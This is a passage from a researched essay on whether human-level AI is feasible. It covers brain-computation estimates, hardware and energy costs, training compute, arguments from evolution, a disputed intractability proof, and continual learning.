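Another method estimates the computing needed for one part of the brain, whose job computers can already do, and scales that up to the whole brain. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and estimated its work at about a billion calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second.

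The retina anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light, whereas Moravec assumed that it only detects edges and motion. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use perhaps 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. Nobody has shown that the retina needs so much arithmetic, and it is more specialised than most of the brain.

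Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. In his middle case, a network as good as a person would need a hundred times more, or 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, and the task would occupy 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which is 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. He calls the inputs "very made-up", and changing them gives results from 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

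Computers have since taken on enough of the brain's work to allow a more direct check. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model does roughly two operations per parameter in use. With 100 billion parameters in use, that is 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. Producing text at the pace of speech, three or four tokens a second, would take less than 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, and writing long chains of reasoning at 100 tokens a second would take about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. These figures are not an estimate for the whole brain, because such a model does not run a body and still fails at some things most people find easy. However, computing power near the bottom of Carlsmith's range is evidently enough for a good deal of written work.

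### The energy limit

Physics seems to set an upper limit on how much computing the brain can do. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at body temperature (about 310 kelvin). The brain uses about 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second.

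Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. Multiplication, for example, replaces two numbers with a product from which they can't be recovered. If each operation erased one bit, an ideal computer running on 20 watts could do at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10<sup>21</sup> if each operation erases eight bits, and to about 10<sup>19</sup> with multiplying circuits like those in current chips, which erase hundreds of bits per operation.

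The calculation limits how much ordinary arithmetic a 20-watt device could do, but matching the brain could take more than that, because the brain may not be doing anything like ordinary arithmetic. Water sloshing in a glass gives off very little heat, yet a computer would need an astronomical number of operations to track every molecule. If thinking depended on physical detail in that way, imitating it could take far more operations than the ceiling. In theory, a device could also carry out very long calculations while erasing hardly any bits, though it would need some extra steps and memory.

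Carlsmith nonetheless thinks the requirement probably does not exceed the ceiling, and several of his experts were quite confident that it falls far below. The better arguments for this concern how much energy the brain's parts give off as heat. If 10<sup>14</sup> spikes reach synapses each second, the brain has 2 × 10<sup>-13</sup> joules available for each, about 70 million times Landauer's limit. The brain therefore probably does far less computation than physics would allow with that energy. This is a sensible inference about the brain's hardware, but physics alone does not prove it.

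### Moving information around

Fast arithmetic doesn't help if data arrives too slowly, so Carlsmith also looked briefly at communication. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain moves information no better than a single V100, the $10,000 chip that Carlsmith used for comparison. That might suggest that the brain's work requires 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less.

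Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, used a measure called traversed edges per second (TEPS), which counts how many links in a network a computer can follow each second. She counted each spike crossing a synapse as one link followed and estimated that the brain performs at 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. Sequoia, the best supercomputer on this test at the time, reached 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Renting computers that matched the brain's estimated TEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and Grace expected the price to fall to $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years.

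Her organisation, AI Impacts, later converted the result into FLOP/s. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS, which implies between 10<sup>16</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. The conversion works only if the ratio of arithmetic to communication is similar in brains and supercomputers, which there is little reason to expect.

Carlsmith bases his judgement that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is probably enough mostly on the number of signals between cells. He put the chance that the brain's work requires more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent. These are one philosopher's considered guesses, and he warns in Open Philanthropy's full report that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures.

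Later estimates have mostly been close to Carlsmith's. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his figure of 10<sup>15</sup>, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup>. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts with his figure and raises it to about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. This agreement adds little support for his estimate, since two of the three start from it.

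### The case for higher figures

The highest estimates usually come from looking closely at single neurons. Dendrites carry signals to the cell body, but their branches can also produce local spikes, so one neuron may combine its inputs in several stages before it fires. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained deep neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith notes that running a network like theirs for every neuron in the brain could take about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* likewise says that counting what dendrites do, and then slower processes involving chemicals and non-neuronal cells, raises the estimate by orders of magnitude.

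Another way to reach 10<sup>21</sup> is to treat each neuron as a small version of the convolutional networks that recognise images. These networks slide a grid of multipliers across their input, and the same mathematics can describe electric charge spreading along a dendrite. Most of the total in this estimate comes from the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and contains most of the brain's neurons.

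Both calculations are better evidence for the amount of computing needed to run one model of a neuron than for the amount needed to think. Convolution takes a lot of computing to model spreading charge, and simpler step-by-step approximations exist. It is doubtful that most of the brain's necessary computing happens in the cerebellum, since a few people are born without one and many of them can still reason and hold a conversation, though they tend to have trouble with movement and speech. A model that copies everything a neuron does also uses computing to reproduce its noise and the work that its neighbours duplicate.

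Evolution gives the high estimates some support. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so animals would probably have lost elaborate dendrites if the dendrites did nothing useful. But they could be useful to an animal without being necessary for recognising a face or planning a journey. Evolution was limited to slow, unreliable cells in a small skull and couldn't start again with a new design, and elaborate dendrites may be just one good way to get more from such cells. Language models have units far simpler than neurons, which is a reason to think that much cognitive work doesn't need elaborate dendrites.

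Copying a particular human brain, as opposed to doing the same work, could take anywhere from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s, according to a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that Zanichelli and colleagues cite. The range is so wide largely because nobody knew how much biological detail an emulation must include.

### What that much computing costs

In 2020, reaching 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s took ten V100 chips, but a single leading chip now exceeds that. NVIDIA's Rubin, which went on sale in 2026, performs 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1.75 × 10<sup>16</sup> on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI work. It has 288 gigabytes of fast memory and can read 19.2 terabytes from it each second. According to the hardware site Hashrate Index, it draws 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the setting.

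NVIDIA sells Rubin in racks of 72. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*, reports a Bank of America estimate of about $6 million for a standard Rubin rack, or $83,000 per chip with its share of the other equipment. NVIDIA also says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of these chips, which is 2.5 kilowatts each. If a chip lasts four years and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the main estimates translate into money as follows:

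| FLOP/s the brain's work takes | Rubin chips at full 16-bit speed | Hardware price | Power | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 1/400 | $200 | 6 watts | Under 1 cent |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1/4 | $21,000 | 625 watts | 66 cents |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 25 | $2.1 million | 63 kilowatts | $66 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 2,500 | $210 million | 6.3 megawatts | $6,600 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 250,000 | $21 billion | 625 megawatts | $660,000 |

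Real programs seldom reach more than about half a chip's full speed, and the table leaves out buildings and staff, so the true costs would be a few times higher. Even so, the hourly cost is below many people's wages across most of Carlsmith's main range. At 10<sup>17</sup> it is about what a professional costs to employ, and at 10<sup>19</sup> hardly any task would justify the expense. Chirimuuta's argument that human-like AI would cost too much to run on digital chips therefore holds only if the brain's chemistry raises the requirement well past 10<sup>17</sup>, and nobody has shown that it does.

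A single data centre could still meet a requirement of 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip introduced in 2022. An H100 performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so the site can perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. It cost $35 billion and has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. If doing one person's thinking took that much computing, a rich company could afford a system to do it, but the economic case for building one would be poor.

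Memory may be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's storage at about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, or roughly one byte per synapse at the high count. Holding that in fast memory would take about 3,500 Rubin chips, costing $290 million, even if the arithmetic needed only a quarter of one chip. The cost is much lower per copy when many copies share the same stored connections, as when AI companies serve thousands of users with one set of parameters. Those 3,500 chips could do the arithmetic for about 14,000 copies at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each. Copies that each learned different things would need some storage of their own, and the cost would rise with the amount.

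Measuring arithmetic alone can also give a wrong idea of how fast hardware is improving. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

### Energy

Critics of AI often point out that the brain runs on 20 watts. If its work takes 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Rubin chips would use 625 watts to do it, about thirty times as much. But the FLOP/s estimate is uncertain. At 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, the chips would use less power than the brain, and at 10<sup>17</sup> they would use about 3,000 times as much. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, NVIDIA's B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. At that pace, a thirtyfold gap would close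 in about twelve years.

Machines need not match the brain's energy efficiency to be worth running. A machine that used 10,000 times the brain's power would draw 200 kilowatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is cheap for work that a lawyer or an engineer would otherwise do. Efficiency matters much more to how many such machines could run. Epoch AI puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at tens of gigawatts by late 2025. Thirty gigawatts would run only 150,000 machines at 200 kilowatts each, but 48 million at 625 watts. An inefficient design could thus replace some experts but would use far too much power to replace a workforce.

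Machines compare better with the brain on energy per task than on power. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling. A brain uses that much in about 43 seconds. If the reply does what would have taken a person five minutes, the machine has used about a seventh of the energy that the person's brain would have, not counting the rest of the body. But a median prompt is an easy task. NVIDIA says that agents, which work through many steps on their own, use up to 15 times as many tokens as older applications. Fifteen times Google's figure would be 3.6 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about eleven minutes. An agent that finished an hour's work would still use less energy than a brain, but the energy would be wasted if the agent failed and someone had to redo the work.

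Some engineers hope to narrow the gap with neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain such as keeping memory beside the circuits that use it, or sending signals only when something changes. Moving data between memory and processor takes much of an ordinary chip's energy, so keeping the two close together can save energy. In 2023, Dharmendra Modha and colleagues at IBM reported that their NorthPole chip recognised 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with comparable technology. But NorthPole has only a few hundred megabytes of memory, so a large language model has to be spread across many chips.

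Systems that imitate spiking neurons are still far less energy-efficient than the brain. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws up to 2,600 watts. Scaled up to the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, it would need between 2 and 20 megawatts, at least 100,000 times what the brain uses. Intel says its neurons can run 20 times faster than biological ones, but a large gap remains even after adjusting for that speed. Nearly all leading AI systems still run on conventional chips.

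### A lifetime of learning

The figures so far cover running a finished system, but a system also has to learn. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain that does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by age thirty. A 100-megawatt data centre of Rubin chips running at full 16-bit speed could do that many operations in under two hours.

Developers passed this mark some time ago. OpenAI used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020 and more than 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10<sup>27</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, roughly a thousand human lifetimes by this measure. Anthropic, however, has stated that its frontier models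 have mostly used no more than 10<sup>26</sup>, and in many cases considerably less (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

Carlsmith's range gives a lifetime figure of 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the largest training runs exceed the top of it. A lifetime's computing would remain far out of reach, at 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, only if the brain needs something like 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. A shortage of computing therefore probably does not explain whatever people can still learn that machines cannot. GPT-4's training used over ten times the central estimate, yet the model could not do most skilled jobs, so a lifetime's worth of computing was not sufficient with the methods of 2023.

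The comparison is unfair in some respects. Evolution shaped a newborn's brain wiring over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a network usually begins training with random parameters. A training run also produces a model that knows far more facts and languages than any one person, and millions of people can use it. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours of energy in thirty years, which would cost about $530 as electricity. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take at least 87 million kilowatt-hours on Rubin chips, more than 16,000 times as much, but the developer pays for it only once. Divided among a million users, it comes to 87 kilowatt-hours each.

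People's clearest advantage is that they learn from far less data. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a person learns from about 200 million tokens of language, compared with 30 trillion in a model's training set. The figure for people leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches, so the real gap is smaller, though it probably remains. The paper also reports that when the amount of text is fixed, suitably tuned models keep improving as developers use more computing to train larger networks and make more passes over the same data. Developers may therefore be able to offset part of the models' disadvantage with computing, which is easier to buy than new text.

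## Whether people can find a design that works

Companies can buy computing power, but someone still has to find a program that uses it to do the brain's cognitive work. For most of AI's history, the main reason to expect success was that evolution had produced a thinking brain without foresight. Neural networks have since provided a better reason, because training them keeps producing programs that nobody knew how to write. Critics doubt that either reason is enough, and one group has published what it calls a proof that learning to behave like a person is impossible in practice.

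### The argument from evolution

Moravec inferred from evolution's success that engineers should manage the same thing fairly soon. The philosopher David Chalmers put the thought more carefully in 2010. Evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, without miracles, so people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spell out the steps this leaves unstated:

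1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not very hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Step 3 assumes that engineers are good at solving problems of this kind, and the history of life is no evidence of that. Anyone already confident enough in engineers does not need the argument. Engineers do have some clear advantages over natural selection, though. They can select for ability alone and set tests that get harder in small steps. Natural selection was not directed toward intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it often worked against cleverer animals because their brains used more energy and took longer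 to mature.

A more literal version of the argument is that we could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take. The world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (10<sup>5</sup>), that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. Other animals might raise the total to 10<sup>25</sup>. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s, depending mostly on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre is still some seven billion times too slow for the lowest figure. A cleverer search would need far less computing power, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of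 magnitude, so their estimate cannot support a forecast.

### Selection effects

Step 2 has a subtler problem, which is that we can't tell how hard intelligence is to evolve by looking only at our own ancestry. Intelligent observers would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet whether this happens on almost every planet with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

How much this matters depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. Philosophers have two leading proposals. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

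Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Under self-sampling alone, someone who wakes in one of these rooms without knowing its number should think heads and tails equally likely. With self-indication added, they should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. If they then learn that their room is among the first ten, the probability of heads rises to 100/101 under self-sampling alone, while with self-indication added, heads and tails become equally likely.

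Self-indication completely removes the objection when applied to evolution. If easy evolution would produce 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us, then our existence multiplies the odds that evolution is easy by the same factor. But this result seems too strong to rely on, because it would outweigh almost any biological evidence to the contrary, and because the same rule implies that anyone who gives the slightest credence to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain that there are.

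Under self-sampling, the conclusion depends more on the evidence. The selection effect guarantees only that our own line of descent succeeded, so abilities that evolved separately in other lines are still evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Getting from a simple nervous system to fairly clever behaviour was evidently not a fluke.

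The evidence does not cover the first or last steps in the evolution of human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once, so luck may have played a large part in their origin. No other species has reached human ability, although humans may have got there first and shut out their rivals. The shared ancestor of intelligent animals might also have carried some obscure gene that made later intelligence possible, much as eyes in very different animals all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins.

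The timing of evolution on Earth gives some evidence about how much luck intelligence required. One model assumes that intelligence requires *n* steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time *t* is then proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven such steps, only about a fifth of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did, since (4.5/5.6)<sup>7</sup> is about 0.2. With a hundred steps, the fraction is below one in a billion. The model therefore makes a long series of such steps very unlikely, and it suggests that at most one happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But it sets no limit on how improbable each step was,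 so intelligence may still have depended on a few extremely unlikely events.

Such luck matters to engineers only if it went into the design of brains. If the improbable step was the origin of life or of complex cells, they don't have to repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not destroy it. That seems right, but the weakened argument gives only some reason to think that the problem is not absurdly hard, and almost no guidance on whether solving it would take ten years or three hundred.

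### Birds and aeroplanes

Sceptics often list things that brains have and artificial networks lack, such as chemical signalling, the growth of new neurons and the ability to reorganise after an injury. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, argued in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that such lists are almost no evidence that AI is difficult. He pointed out that evolution would have made the brain complicated, efficient and puzzling even if a simple network ten times the size could do the same work, because animals could not have fed such a network or got it through the birth canal. A design that needed ten times the experience would have meant a far longer childhood, with more exposure to predators. Some of the brain's complexity may also serve to make an animal want food and mates, rather than contribute to its ability.

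Kokotajlo uses flight as a precedent. Aeroplanes with propellers and fixed wings arrived soon after the 1890s, when a sceptic could still have objected that nobody knew how buzzards soared without flapping or how birds kept their balance in the air. Engineers still lack a complete theory of flapping flight. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected figures for early engines and found that power per unit of weight had been rising for decades. The Wright brothers flew at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. He concluded that progress in engines determined the decade in which people first flew, while insight and experiment determined who did it first.

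Stronger engines also made a workable aircraft easier to design. Someone with an engine a hundred times more powerful for its weight could get a very crude machine off the ground. Kokotajlo expects larger networks and longer training to make a workable design easier to find in the same way. He does not claim that enlarging a bad design makes it work, and he accepts that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed with any engine.

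This argument succeeds against the lists, because if the brain would look equally intricate whether AI was easy or hard, its intricacy isn't evidence either way. The comparison with flight is a much weaker reason to expect success once computers are big enough, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. It is one example, chosen after everyone knew how it turned out, and he wanted someone to study other cases in which people tried to build what nature already had. Some of those attempts have gone badly, and there is still no machine that can build a copy of itself from simple chemicals, as bacteria do.

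Flight was also a narrower goal. An aeroplane is useful if it stays up and goes where the pilot wants, even though it cannot land on a twig, find its own food or repair a torn wing. The larger argument about AI needs machines to match people on most cognitive tasks, which may well include the equivalents of the bird abilities that aeroplanes do without. GPT-4 reached a human lifetime's worth of computing, but this proved less decisive for AI than matching bird muscle was for flight.

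Kokotajlo says a good objection would have to name a property of brains, show that AI needs it, and show that researchers are unlikely to find it soon after they have enough computing power. Few lists of differences between brains and AI attempt this.

### A proof that learning is intractable

An objection from computer science avoids the problem because it involves no claim about how brains are built. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that nobody can feasibly produce human-like or human-level AI by learning from data. It describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent.

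Dr Ingenia collects examples from a distribution *D*. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that behaves like a person. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, then a random guess is human-like with probability |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*|. The program only has to do slightly better:

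Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(*n*) may be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*, and the engineer is allowed to fail most of the time. van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made the task this easy, because if even this is infeasible, doing it properly with messy data must be harder still.

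A problem is tractable if the work it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. To show that Dr Ingenia's problem is not, the proof connects it to another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Someone supplies examples with labels of 0 or 1 and promises that one of two things is true. Either a small, efficient program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing.
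2. Deciding which is true is intractable, by a 2022 result of the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara.
3. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Anyone could feed it these examples, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on new ones.
4. A program that beat chance would show that the labels were predictable, and repeated failure would show that they were not.
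5. The method would therefore solve an intractable problem, so it cannot exist.

van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions from this. They write that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that fail to capture human behaviour even approximately. They also argue that nobody can get round the result by modelling one ability at a time, because putting the pieces together would solve the same intractable problem.

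The mistake is in the third step. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that a method that learns human behaviour need not work on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. He notes that human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, and the photographs they look at have regularities that random patterns lack. The proof assumes a method that can learn from any distribution and shows that none exists, but computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions cannot be learned efficiently.

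Guerzhoy also shows that the proof's mathematics stays the same if "human-like behaviour" is replaced with "recognising the objects in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. The proof would therefore rule out something neural networks have been learning to do since 2012.

Anyone trying to repair the proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns to others, which can make a particular problem easy even when a blind search would be hopeless. Concentrating on the hardest parts of human behaviour does not obviously help. For example, no method could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but nobody needs AI to do that. Guerzhoy adds that he has not proved that learning human-like behaviour is feasible.

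Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete, and so almost certainly intractable in general, to decide whether a network with only two hidden units and one output can fit a given set of examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) concludes from this only that the existence of good parameters does not guarantee that training will find them. Their proof concerns the worst case, which is often a poor guide to practice, and developers routinely train vastly larger networks. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) describes the same contrast in automated mathematics, where theorems in a single logical system can look intractable when someone picks them to be difficult, but much easier when they reuse familiar definitions and patterns of proof. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that if a system has to do well under every possible mix of tasks, its score equals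 its score on its worst task, a standard by which people would also do badly.

Language models also seem to meet van Rooij and colleagues' low bar for at least one kind of behaviour. Given thousands of words that a person has written, they choose a plausible next word far more often than a random guess would. A defender could answer that no result at a particular size can refute the theorem, because it describes what happens as situations grow indefinitely. But for the same reason, the theorem sets no limit at any particular size, including the size of the situations people actually face.

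A later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), offers evolution as a counterexample. Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing them was intractable, then either P ≠ NP, a widely held conjecture about computation, is false, or something exponentially unlikely happened here and a selection effect, the problem Shulman and Bostrom raise, hides how unlikely it was. Evolution does not quite match the problem van Rooij and colleagues describe, because their engineer has to reproduce behaviour that already exists, while evolution had no target. Children are a better counterexample. They learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, so learning human behaviour is feasible for a learner with the right starting point. The theorem does not address whether engineers can find such a starting point in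 practice.

### What training has found

The record of neural networks is better evidence than any of these arguments. Developers choose a network's general layout, the data and a way of scoring its outputs. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates how a slight change to each parameter would affect the score, and adjusts all the parameters together to improve it. After many repetitions, the network can do things that its developers could not have programmed by hand and often cannot explain. Developers have trained networks this way to recognise photographs, hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, without needing neuroscientists to work out first how the brain does these things. Turing hoped that an experimenter could improve a child machine faster than evolution could, and in these fields that has happened.

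Gradient descent uses information from failures much more efficiently than natural selection does. Mutations are random, and selection depends only on how well the whole animal does, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every parameter. Rerunning evolution in a year would take about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP by Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate, some 600 billion times more than the largest training run in Epoch AI's records.

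That comparison overstates what the engineers achieved, because they did not start from nothing. A language model learns from text written by people who already had brains, languages and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how easily intelligence arises where there was none before. This hardly matters for the argument about AI, because engineers need a design that works and are free to copy what evolution and culture have already produced.

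Training may work so well partly because networks favour simple patterns. The number of possible rules grows roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>, where *K* is the length of a rule's shortest description, so a learner with no preferences would find countless complicated rules that fit its examples by accident. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* reports that networks' preference for a rule falls as about 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, which is enough to cancel that growth. A slightly weaker preference would make learning much harder. Guerzhoy says any repaired proof would have to take this kind of inductive bias into account. The bias helps only where there are simple patterns to find, but much of language, vision and mathematics evidently contains them.

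The record supports the premise that people can find a design that works, at least for a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't show that the same method will cover the rest. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, gives a very favorable account of what networks learn by predicting sequences, and describes them as approximating an ideal general-purpose predictor. But it concludes that prediction alone is not enough for a system that has to act, because acting changes what the system will see next. This criticism applies only to training by prediction alone, and developers already add other kinds of training, including training by reward.

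### Learning after training

Continual learning is the most prominent candidate for a missing ingredient. People get better at a new job as they do it, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, however long the model is used.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build systems that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complicated than any system in it that the system can learn only an approximation and must keep updating it. For the same reason, they think it is "a big mistake" to rely on synthetic (computer-generated) training data. Sutton estimates that large language models amount to roughly a quarter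 of intelligence.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the parameters for new material damages what the network learned earlier. Sutton believes that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he helped to develop that keeps resetting a small share of a network's least useful units so that the network can go on learning. Retaining old knowledge is a separate problem, however, and a cure would have to solve both in a model as large as the leading ones. Sutton also has a company to promote. But if he is right, his criticism of today's models supports the larger argument, because the ability they lack could soon be added.

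His objection to synthetic data is stronger in some fields than in others. AlphaGo Zero was able to learn Go entirely from games against itself because a computer can apply the game's rules perfectly. A proof checker makes similar training possible in mathematics. No one has a comparable simulator for running a hospital ward or negotiating a merger.

Present models can also adapt without changing their parameters. They can use anything in their input, including instructions, worked examples and the record of an earlier failure, and a system can save notes to a file and read them the next day. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* argues that training should equip a model to reason about new problems instead of applying a fixed rule from its training. Such reasoning works especially well when the model can check its attempts, as when it writes code that has to pass a set of tests. Developers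 also release retrained models, so lasting learning does happen, but in batches and under the developer's control.

Notes are a poor substitute for some kinds of learning. A person could keep excellent notes on how to play the violin and still be unable to play it. Much of what an experienced nurse or manager knows is probably just as hard to learn from notes. A model that had to reread a year of notes before every decision would also be slow and expensive. It is still unclear how far longer inputs and better notes can make up for these problems.

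Kokotajlo applied his own test to a related weakness, the large amount of data that networks need. He thought the best version of that objection would be that the most important jobs, such as managing companies, designing chips or writing papers on AI theory, offer too little data for a slow learner. By the time the system had enough experience, the world would have changed or the system would have made too many expensive mistakes. Anyone making the objection would also have to show that larger networks could not overcome this problem. Kokotajlo was not persuaded, and suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally good case against flying machines based on their energy efficiency.

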